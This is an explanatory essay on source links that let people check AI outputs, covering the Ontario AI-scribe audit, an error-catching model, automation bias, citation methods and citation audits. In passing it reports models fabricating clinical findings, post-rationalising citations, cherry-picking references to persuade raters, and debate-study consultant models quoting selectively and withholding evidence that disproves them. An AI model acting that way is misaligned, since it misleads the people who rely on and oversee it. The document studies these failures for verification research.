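# Linking AI outputs to their sources so that people can check them

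## What it takes for a source link to catch an error

Many AI systems that summarise, transcribe or answer questions now link their statements to the recording, document or passage behind them. An AI search engine puts a link after the sentence, and a transcription tool may attach a timestamp that plays the matching moment of the recording when clicked. Designers add these links because the systems make mistakes and a person usually has to answer for the result. That person can then compare the output with its source before signing or sending it. Some interfaces hold the result back until the person has looked at the source.

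AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note, made such mistakes when the Canadian province of Ontario was choosing which ones to approve. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that some notes included "no masses found" and some recorded anxiety in the patient, though nobody in the recordings had discussed either. Nine of the 20 approved systems fabricated something, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. These tools change quickly, and participants quoted in a communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the findings apply to those in use through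 summer 2025. The bidders made their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times, as the auditor pointed out, so the test may have understated how often their systems make mistakes.

In a clinic, a doctor would receive such a note as a draft to review. "No masses found" is an ordinary phrase in a medical note, so a doctor who only checks that the draft makes sense will miss the error. To catch it, she has to remember the consultation well or go back to the recording. Similar errors happen outside medicine. Social Work Today relays a social worker's account of a transcription tool that produced a summary indicating suicidal ideation, a subject the client had never raised.

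### Terms

A source is the recording, document or passage that a system used to make its output, or that the output cites. A source link points from a statement in the output to a place in the source, and it can be a citation, a quotation, a highlighted passage or a timestamp. A passage supports a statement if a careful reader would conclude that the statement is true according to the passage. A supported statement can still be false. For example, if a doctor misspeaks and an AI-generated note repeats the mistake, the recording of the visit supports the note even though the note is wrong.

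Verifying a statement means comparing it with its source and judging whether the source supports it. Opening the source is only the first step, and proofreading the output, however carefully, doesn't count. When people report in surveys that they verify AI outputs, they may be including proofreading. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who used generative AI for their documentation at least weekly. On average, they reported verifying 70% of the outputs line by line, but they could have done so without looking at the patient's record.

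Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Friction is any step that an interface adds on purpose before the user may accept, copy or submit an output. A common form is the attestation, a signed or typed statement that the user has reviewed the output. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes from the Ontario scribes, but the scribes had no attestation feature that made doctors confirm they had done so. The auditor recommended that vendors add one.

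### Three designs

Interfaces that rely on sources differ mainly in how much they leave to the user. The loosest design stores the source, perhaps with a link, and a user who has doubts can find the relevant part. A second design puts the source beside the output, so that the user sees the relevant passage or stretch of transcript while reading the statement. The strictest design makes the user consult the source before going on, for instance by keeping the "accept" button inactive until the user has played the clip.

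Under the Ontario recommendation, users would confirm "their review of notes produced". A doctor could truthfully confirm this after reading the note without opening the recording, so an attestation alone is not the strictest design.

In a side-by-side design, what the interface shows next to the output affects whether people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had participants judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. One group worked from the full article, another from the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked closest to the answer, and a third from an AI-written explanation of the answer. Unlike the article and the paragraphs, the explanation is another AI output that would itself need checking, and participants who had it were less likely to detect the errors.

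### The chain

All three designs depend on the same sequence of events. Take a wrong statement in an AI output. For a source link to lead to its correction, five things have to go right, each with some probability:

- *r*: someone kept the source, and the source is itself faithful to what happened;
- *l*: the link leads to the passage that settles the claim;
- *o*: the reader opens it;
- *d*: the reader notices the mismatch;
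- *c*: the reader corrects the statement.

The share of errors caught is the product

r × l × o × d × c.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For example, *d* is the chance of noticing among readers who have opened the right passage of a faithful source. The multiplication is therefore exact, without assuming that the factors are independent. It also means that changing one factor can change a later one without anyone noticing, which causes most of the difficulty with compulsory checking.

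Errors can go unnoticed at every point. Suppose a scribe transcribes the audio and writes the note from the transcript, and the clinic deletes the audio. If the transcript has the wrong drug, the note will match it, and even the most diligent reader won't find the error. That is a failure of *r*. Courts have long dealt with this factor. Evidence law calls the writing or recording itself the original, as opposed to a copy, summary or description of it. It also requires authentication, which means showing enough for a court to find that an item is what the party offering it says it is.

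The factor *l* is especially awkward for fabricated statements. No passage in the recording contains "no masses found", so the link has no obvious target. The best a system can do is link to where the subject would have come up, or leave the statement visibly unlinked. Linking to a loosely related passage is worse, since the reader may be reassured simply because a link is there.

Two measurements correspond roughly to *o* and *d*. The opening rate is the share of source links, or of answers with links, whose source a reader opens. It counts links on both true and false statements, whereas *o* concerns only the false ones. If readers are good at spotting doubtful statements, *o* will be higher than the opening rate, but if the errors look as ordinary as "no masses found", the two will be about the same. The detection rate is the share of wrong statements that a reader marks as wrong, or corrects,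 after seeing the source. It estimates *d* if readers in the experiment only have to mark errors, but also includes *c* if they have to correct the text.

Source links can't catch omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Of the 20 approved Ontario systems, 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. To find such omissions, a reader has to go through the source and check whether each important detail is also in the note. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that a fluent summary gives no sign that something is missing, so they favour checking drafts against the record over reading them for plausibility.

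### A worked example

These round, invented numbers show how the five rates multiply. A system makes 1,000 wrong statements, and a faithful source exists for 950 of them (r = 0.95). The link leads to the right passage for 760 of those (l = 0.8). Readers open one in ten of these links, or 76 (o = 0.1). They notice the mismatch in about 53 cases (d = 0.7) and correct about 48 (c = 0.9). The system catches about 5% of its errors, even though it has good records, decent links and fairly attentive readers.

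| Invented case | r | l | o | d | c | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader may open the source | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | about 5% |
| Reader must open it, and reads as carefully | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | about 48% |
| Reader must open it, and reads half as carefully | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.9 | about 24% |
| Reader must open it, and reads a tenth as carefully | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.9 | about 5% |

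The low opening rate is the main reason the catch rate in the first row is so low. Forcing readers to open every source would multiply the catch rate by ten if nothing else changed, but readers would probably pay less attention. Those who chose to open one source in ten were presumably curious or suspicious, and most of those forced to open them all are not. If their attention halves, the catch rate is about 24%, still nearly five times the voluntary figure. On these numbers, forcing stops helping only when *d* falls to a tenth of its old value, at which point people are clicking through without really checking. Even a perfect forced reader (o = 1, d = 1) would catch only 68% of errors, because the other three factors don't depend on how diligent the reader is.

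The product does not include the minutes readers spend confirming true statements, or the true statements they wrongly "correct". It also measures the share of errors caught rather than the number that reach the patient's file or the court. A tool that makes half as many errors may leave fewer in the final text even if its users catch a smaller share of them.

To evaluate a real system, we need to know the size of each factor, and above all whether *d* falls when people are required to check and do so repeatedly. Research on automation had already given two reasons to worry about *d* before language models existed.

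### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and so make errors that one would otherwise have avoided. These include errors of commission, such as approving the invented "no masses found", and errors of omission, such as missing an absent diagnosis because nothing prompted the reader to think of it. Human-factors researchers also use the word complacency, for monitoring a system less closely than it warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor checking AI text between appointments is in much the same position. In the Romanian survey, staff who trusted the accuracy of AI text more reported verifying less of it (a rank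 correlation of −0.31). Those who had encountered a clinically relevant error reported verifying 74% of outputs, against 64% for those who had not. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so trust may reduce checking, or people who check little may never find a reason to trust less. Automation bias can lower *o* in the chain, because the reader sees no need to look, and also *d*, because a reader who expects agreement tends to find it.

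### The vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's performance as they keep watching for something rare. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the first major laboratory studies to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948. His participants watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements and missed more as time went on. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on detecting the decrement from brain recordings, reports that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15.

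Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this to operators of chemical plants and similar installations, whose main remaining job was to watch automatic controls. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. The usual remedy was to make them log the readings, but this failed because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Requiring readers to click a source link could fail in the same way, since they can open a source without checking it.

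The analogy is imperfect because Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, while a wrong sentence stays on the page and reviewers set their own pace. Bainbridge's operators also had no practical way to check the computer's decisions one by one, whereas a doctor with a recording does. So the half-hour figure may not carry over. The slower process looks more relevant, because it depends on the system being usually right, and AI tools are getting better. It also affects how to interpret experiments. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants saw answers that were wrong 30% of the time. People who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert, and may well catch a larger share of them than they would if only one answer in 200 were wrong.

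There is some dispute about what declines. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, separates sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, from the criterion, how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. A lower *d* could come from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the fall comes from a shift in criterion, driven by motivation and effort, and that people lose less sensitivity than researchers once assumed. *Beyond detection rate* warns that detection rates alone cannot separate the two. The same is true of source checking, because a reader who marked every statement as wrong would score a perfect *d*.

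If expectations shift readers' criterion for judging something an error, then readers who expect errors should find more of them. One way to keep up that expectation is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes in an output to test whether the reviewer is reading. Bainbridge considered raising the number of signals artificially, but thought it a mistake to do so by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. With a seeded error, the interface can reveal afterwards that the mistake was planted, which may or may not be enough to preserve trust.

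## How a system attaches a statement to its source

A reader can compare a statement with its source only if the link leads to the right passage (the factor *l* in the chain). How often it does depends a good deal on how the system makes its links. Five methods are common, and a product can combine several.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | A question and numbered passages | Sentences ending in passage numbers | The passage doesn't support the sentence |
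| Searching afterwards | A finished draft and a set of documents | The same draft with links | The passage only resembles the sentence |
| Checked quotation | A quotation from the model, and the source | "Found" or "not found" | The quotation is genuine but misleading |
| Pointer or copied field | Text in numbered pieces, or a table of data | A location, or a value that software copied | The location exists but is irrelevant |
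| Timestamp | A recording and its transcript | A sentence that plays a clip | The transcript is wrong and nobody plays the clip |

### Citing while writing

AI search tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages related to the question, numbers them and puts them into the model's prompt. The prompt also contains instructions for the model to answer from these passages and to end each sentence with a passage number, which the interface turns into a link.

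Without retrieved passages, the model has to write its references from memory, and it makes some of them up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references that AI models supplied for academic writing, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of them and the newer GPT-5-mini invented 11.4%, the lowest rate in the audit. Newer models were not always better, since Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate.

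Retrieval ensures that the passages exist, but the model produces a passage number the same way it produces any other word, by predicting what comes next. It can therefore cite a passage it didn't use, or answer without using any of them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a passage to cite. If it picks one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it picks one about Berlin's nightlife because the word matches, the citation is also incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call finding a citation for an answer the model already had post-rationalisation, and found it in up to 57% of citations.

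Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a version of the same test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model first answered a question from five passages. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in its answer to the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model first answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

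The 57% is not directly comparable because Wallat and colleagues used a much larger model and, according to Khan and Bhuyan, counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. These words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nobody plants them, because the model wrote them in the first place.

A correct link helps a reader check whether a passage supports a sentence, even if the citation isn't faithful to what happened inside the model. Faithfulness still matters indirectly, because a model that answers from memory may not follow the document when the two disagree, for example when a patient takes an unusual dose. The Batman case also suggests that a few shared words can be enough for a system to link a statement to a passage. Such a passage will look right at a glance, so these wrong links probably lower *d* as well as *l*.

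The model also chooses which sentences get a link. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences, asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more, and gave 11 models the same task. Every model chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, by between 0.6% (GPT-5) and 22.6% (Mistral Small). The models also chose sentences that named a person less often, by up to 20.1%. Readers can't check doses, dates and names by common sense, so these are bad places to leave out a link. The best models agreed with the human choice on about 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That may be better than it looks, because only one person judged each pair and we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

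### Searching for support afterwards

In the second method, the model writes the whole text without links. A separate program then searches the documents for the best match for each sentence and attaches it. The program may first use another model to check whether the match supports the sentence.

A search program can look for sources for text that already exists, whoever wrote it. It can also report that it found nothing, which would be the right result for a fabricated statement such as "no masses found". But the program always ranks some passage first, so someone has to decide how close a match must be to become a link. If the threshold is too low, the fabricated statement gets linked to the nearest related remark. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a passage supports a statement, since "the patient reports chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain" differ by only one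 word but have opposite meanings.

Wallat and colleagues classify links added after the text is written as unfaithful by design, since they play no part in the writing, but such links can still be correct. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly every method. On one set of open questions, the more elaborate method of citing afterwards covered 75% of the sources it should have cited, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness, a measure that combines citation precision and recall, but covered only 27% of the sources. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the sources.

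Two library staff also read samples of the output and found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference set in 37% of the cases that cited afterwards and 41% of those that cited while writing. These averages include methods without retrieval. Adding retrieval mattered more than whether the system cited during or after writing. On the fact-checking set, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. Stronger models would presumably do better either way, and the gap between the two approaches could be different.

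### Checking a quotation word for word

Here the model supplies a quotation along with its statement, and ordinary software looks for the quotation in the source. The check is a few lines long:

```
function check_quotation(quotation, source):
    q = tidy(quotation)     # make spaces, line breaks and
    s = tidy(source)        # quotation marks uniform
    if q is empty:
        return "no quotation"
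    places = every position in s where q begins
    if places is empty:
        return "not found"
    return "found", places
```

If the result is "found", the words occur in the stored source, in that order, which rules out an invented quotation. The check guarantees nothing else, so the quotation may not support the model's statement. Suppose a patient says, "I was afraid it was cancer, but the biopsy came back clear." If the model writes that the patient has had cancer and quotes "it was cancer", the check still returns "found".

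A program could catch some of these cases by requiring whole sentences, but the relevant context may be further away. A patient who answers "yes, every day" may be talking about walking or drinking, depending on the question. The check also can't detect whether the speaker was joking or whether the source is reliable. The function returns every matching position because short phrases recur, and an interface that always jumps to the first match will sometimes show the wrong passage.

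Developers may want to loosen the match, since text from a PDF often contains stray hyphens and broken words that make a genuine quotation fail. But a looser match can also accept a quotation whose meaning has changed. In a sentence of 100 characters, dropping "not" and the space after it changes only 4% of the characters, so a program that accepts 95% similarity would accept the altered sentence.

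Software can also prevent a model from misquoting a document. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter question-answering model built at DeepMind. The model writes its answer, then the title of a document, then a quotation between special marks. Between those marks, the software lets it write only text that matches the document. Without this constraint, the largest model produced a perfect quotation about 75% of the time after a short round of training.

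Exact quotations did not ensure good evidence. Before any special training, the model answered questions from a Reddit forum under the constraint, so every quotation was genuine, but human raters found only 20.7% of the answers both plausible and supported. A simpler baseline, in which software picked the sentences closest in wording to the answer, reached 42.1%. The two methods also selected answers differently, so the quotations may not explain the whole gap.

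### Pointers that the model cannot invent

The model can name a location in the source and leave the copying to software. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system that splits a document into sentences before the model sees it. The model gives its citations in a standard format, and software converts them into the quoted text and its location. The location is a range of characters for a plain text file and a range of pages for a PDF. In the documentation's plain text example, the file reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the answer "blue" comes with a pointer to characters 20 to 36.

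The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer, like a checked quotation, leads to a real place in a document, but the sentence there may not support the statement. The feature also can't cite a scanned page that has no extractable text. When a developer asks for a list of values, such as a date and a dose, Anthropic advises checking that each value has a citation, because the system doesn't guarantee one.

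Willison, a software developer, credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version of the idea called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies quotations directly from the source so that the model cannot alter them. Willison notes that building this required complex code before Anthropic offered the feature ready-made.

When the source is a table of data, software can copy values from it directly into the text. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave models the statistics of a basketball game and had them write a report with field names in place of values. For the visiting team's city, the model wrote "visitor.city" and a program filled in "Portland". Readers can hover over a value to see where it came from. The models chose the right field more than 99% of the time. When a program instead searched the finished text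 for values that matched the table, it was right only 35% to 46% of the time. Many fields in a basketball table contain the same number, so a match is weak evidence of which field the number came from.

The model still writes the words around the figure, and these can be wrong even when the figure is copied correctly. For example, "Smith led the team with 30 points" is false if Smith scored 30 but a teammate scored 35. In a test with 60 people, the links cut the time needed to check a report by 20% but did not help people find more errors. The method also needs the source data to be in a table. If another AI system extracts that table from a conversation, such as a medical consultation, its mistakes will pass into the text with links that correctly point to the wrong entries in the table.

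A pointer can also be valid but too coarse. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built summaries of heart-failure patients' histories with the source notes listed at the bottom. A physician who follows a reference to a whole note still has to find the relevant line in it. Some of the eight physicians who tried the summaries valued the references but disliked scrolling down to them, and one suggestion was to show the source when the reader hovers over a statement.

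### From recording to transcript to draft

Programs that draft from speech usually use speech recognition software to turn the recording into a transcript, and a language model to write the draft from that transcript. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at Axon, a company that makes body cameras for police. The language model receives the transcript of the camera's audio but not the audio itself.

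A link from the draft to the recording therefore needs two parts. The first joins a sentence in the draft to a stretch of transcript, by any of the methods above. A developer who uses Anthropic's feature could submit each speaker's turn as a separate block and get back the turn's number. The second part joins that stretch of transcript to the audio. Speech recognisers can store start and end times with the words, so the software can look up the times and play the clip.

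If the link leads only to the transcript, the recogniser's mistakes stay hidden even when the clinic has kept the audio. Suppose a patient says she takes Celebrex, a painkiller for arthritis, and the recogniser writes Celexa, an antidepressant. The quotation check finds "Celexa" in the transcript, and the pointer leads to the right line. The doctor has a chance of hearing the right name only if the link plays the audio clip.

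Wrong words are one of several kinds of transcription error. Kulkarni and colleagues mention traffic noise, radio chatter and people talking at once, any of which can corrupt a transcript. When voices overlap, the recogniser may get every word of "I pushed him first" right but assign the sentence to the wrong person. Recognisers can also produce phrases that nobody said. These look like any other text in the transcript, so a reader can find the error only by listening to the recording. Words that the recogniser drops never reach the draft, so no link can lead to them.

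Engineers usually summarise all this in the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S* is the number of words that the recogniser replaced with others, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words spoken. At a rate of 5%, a consultation of 1,500 words would have about 75 errors. Most might be harmless, because a missing "um" counts as much as a missing "not" in the formula. Dropping one "not" from that consultation raises the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point but can reverse a finding. The formula also doesn't account for who was speaking. A buyer therefore can't work out from the word error rate how many statements in the draft will be wrong, so somebody has to compare the drafts with the recordings.

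Audio links are slow to check, since 40 statements with ten-second clips take nearly seven minutes to play. A clip that starts exactly at the quoted words leaves out the question the patient was answering. A summary sentence may also draw on remarks from several parts of the conversation and need several clips. It seems sensible to show the transcript for speed and keep the audio one click away, particularly for names, numbers and negations.

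### Why AI researchers wanted links

AI researchers also wanted source links so that the people rating answers during training could check them. In training on human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell which answer is true, this process favours answers that sound true, even when they are false.

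In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to make answers easier for raters to judge by having the model quote its sources. Raters often disagree when judging an arbitrary claim, and find it much easier to judge whether a given passage supports it. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. When the model issued the quote command, the software stored the quoted words as a reference only if it found them on the current page. The model then wrote its answer from the stored extracts. They trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people and 21,500 comparisons between answers.

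The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. But the procedure rewards whatever convinces a rater, and Nakano and colleagues warned that it encourages a model to cherry-pick its references. They also thought that citations could make answers look more authoritative than they were, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

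GopherCite narrowed the evidence for each answer to a short quotation. Raters saw the two side by side and marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. The system writes its answer before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues say they did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

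Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. They point out that the format was part of the cause. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not give people wings, so a system that must quote a source has little to quote in support of the true answer.

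One proposed remedy for selective evidence is to have a second model argue back. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. In a debate, two models argued for different answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. Software checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations.

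Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The presence of an opponent probably explains why debate did better than consultancy, since consultants and debaters had the same tool for verifying quotations. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. The consultant had often quoted passages that seemed to fit its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Making consultants more persuasive lowered the accuracy of AI judges, while making debaters more persuasive raised it.

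The verified label worked as intended here, but judges still made mistakes because they saw only the passages the consultant chose to quote. By contrast, most people who check an AI output can open the source and read the text around the quotation, though an interface that shows only the quotation makes this harder. Judges also got some debates wrong, and in 67% of those, the model with the right answer had made poor use of the available quotations.

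### Training that rewards good citations

Many search agents, which are models that run their own searches, now learn from a program that rewards them when their final answer matches a known correct one. This training doesn't seem to improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same small Qwen model. Two post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible. The agents also worked from passages that the experimenters supplied, not from their own searches.

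Several projects have therefore made citations part of the reward. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used questions that take several steps to solve. A model first splits each question into the simple facts that a full solution has to establish. After the agent answers, a judge model counts how many of those facts the agent identified, supported with cited pages and connected to its final answer. The reward for one attempt is

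R = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × O × F

where *O* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *F* is the share of facts established, relative to the best attempt at the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. On BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research, a 30-billion-parameter agent that trained with this reward got 24.8% of questions right, against 18.9% for one that trained on answers alone.

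That gain is in correct answers, and the individual links may not have improved as much. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an agent earns the same reward even if it puts links after the wrong sentences. Zhang and colleagues count no more than 20 cited pages because an agent could otherwise increase its reward by citing huge numbers of them.

Others reward the location itself. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific author cited at a given point, rewarding it only for picking that paper. This is easy to score, but authors don't always cite the best source, and another paper might support the sentence equally well. *MCite-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. Part of its reward depends on the overlap between the region the model points to and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they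 cover. Such pointers might eventually work on scanned pages where text-based citations can't.

All these rewards depend on a definition of a good citation, and small choices in that definition matter. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% of its citation reward for support and 40% for structure. Under its instructions, the judge model should rate a statement "fully supported" if the passage supports most of the information in it and the two are almost identical. A sentence with the right drug and the wrong dose could meet both conditions. A model that learns from such a judge may get full marks for an error that a reader would have to follow the source link to catch.

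## How often the cited passage supports the statement

An answer's citations can fail in two ways: some sentences may lack the support they need, and some links may lead to pages that support nothing in the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured the two separately:

Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that make a claim about the world

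Citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A system that cited every web page for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu and colleagues count every claim about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone.

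Here is an invented answer about a bridge, with five sentences and six citations to pages A to E.

| Sentence | What the pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 (A). | A gives 1931 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 420 metres long and carries trams (B, C). | B gives only the length, C mentions only the trams | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It replaced a ferry that began in 1850 (D). | D gives 1870 for the ferry | No | 0 of 1 |
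| Engineers strengthened it in 1988 (A, E). | A describes the work, E is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| About 30,000 people cross it every day. | No citation | No | none |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%.

Neither number measures the factor *l* in the chain, which is the chance that the link on a wrong statement leads to the passage that shows it is wrong. The ferry citation counts against precision, but it may be the most useful link in the answer, because a reader who opens page D will see the right year. The link to page E also counts against precision, but doesn't help the reader check anything. Audits usually label both "unsupported", so if 30% of a system's citations fail, we don't know how many would expose an error and how many are bad links.

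### Who decides what counts as support

Liu and colleagues used human raters, who asked whether a reader would accept the sentence with "according to the cited pages" in front of it. This is slow, and people disagree. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, scored the answers of legal research tools by hand, and then had another person score 48 of them again from the written criteria alone. The two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches, was 0.77:

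kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. Even though the labelers had legal expertise and detailed criteria, their labels differed on about one answer in seven.

An entailment model is a cheaper judge: a classifier that takes a passage and a statement and predicts whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. This task is also hard for classifiers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80%, averaged over supported and unsupported cases.

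Most recent audits instead give a general language model the page and the statement, and ask whether the page supports the statement. *SourceCheckup*, a project on medical answers, used GPT-4 in this way. Its first paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the doctors agreed with one another less often than that. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, since a consensus evens out individual mistakes and is easier to agree with than a single doctor. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker result on general web questions, where the model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones over 100 checks, which the paper calls moderate.

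Judges' mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time, on supported and unsupported statements alike, and 95% of a system's statements really have support. The judge will pass

0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 84%

of them. The better the system, the more of its apparent errors are really the judge's, so automated audits may make the best systems look worse than they are. A judge that tends to give statements the benefit of the doubt would have the opposite effect.

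### What the audits found

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published the final results of the *SourceCheckup* audit in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about claims that fact-checkers had debunked, using a single Llama model as the judge. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers to questions about the news.

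| Audit | Tested | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | February–March 2023 | 4 search engines, 1,450 queries each | People | Recall 51.5%, precision 74.5% |
| Magesh and colleagues | March–May 2024 | 3 legal research tools, 202 queries | Legal experts | 17–33% of answers false or wrongly cited |
| Wu and colleagues | Published April 2025 | GPT-4o with web search, medical questions | GPT-4 | About 70% of statements supported |
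| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 4 free assistants, 2,709 answers | Journalists | 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems |
| Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | 9 search and research systems, 303 questions | GPT-5 | 31–79% of citations accurate |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Second half of 2025 | 4 assistants, 100 claims | Llama 3.3 | 74–86% of statements supported |
| Onweller and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 14 models, 130 queries | Language model | 24–77% of cited statements supported |

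The audits in the table count different things, so the table doesn't show a trend. Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers, so a single bad statement made the answer fail. Westlaw's tool had the highest failure rate and wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to go wrong. Vykopal and colleagues were more lenient. When part of an answer had no link of its own, they checked it against every source in the conversation, which few readers would do.

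In the medical audit, nearly half of the answers from GPT-4o with web search contained something that their sources didn't fully support. If 30% of statements lacked support and these were spread randomly, about 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one. So the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers, and a reader who finds one bad link has good reason to check the others in that answer.

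#### Research agents

Onweller and colleagues tested research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the cited statements. Someone who opens a link and glances at the page will usually see relevant material, even if the page doesn't support the claim. If that satisfies them, *d* will be low even when they open every link.

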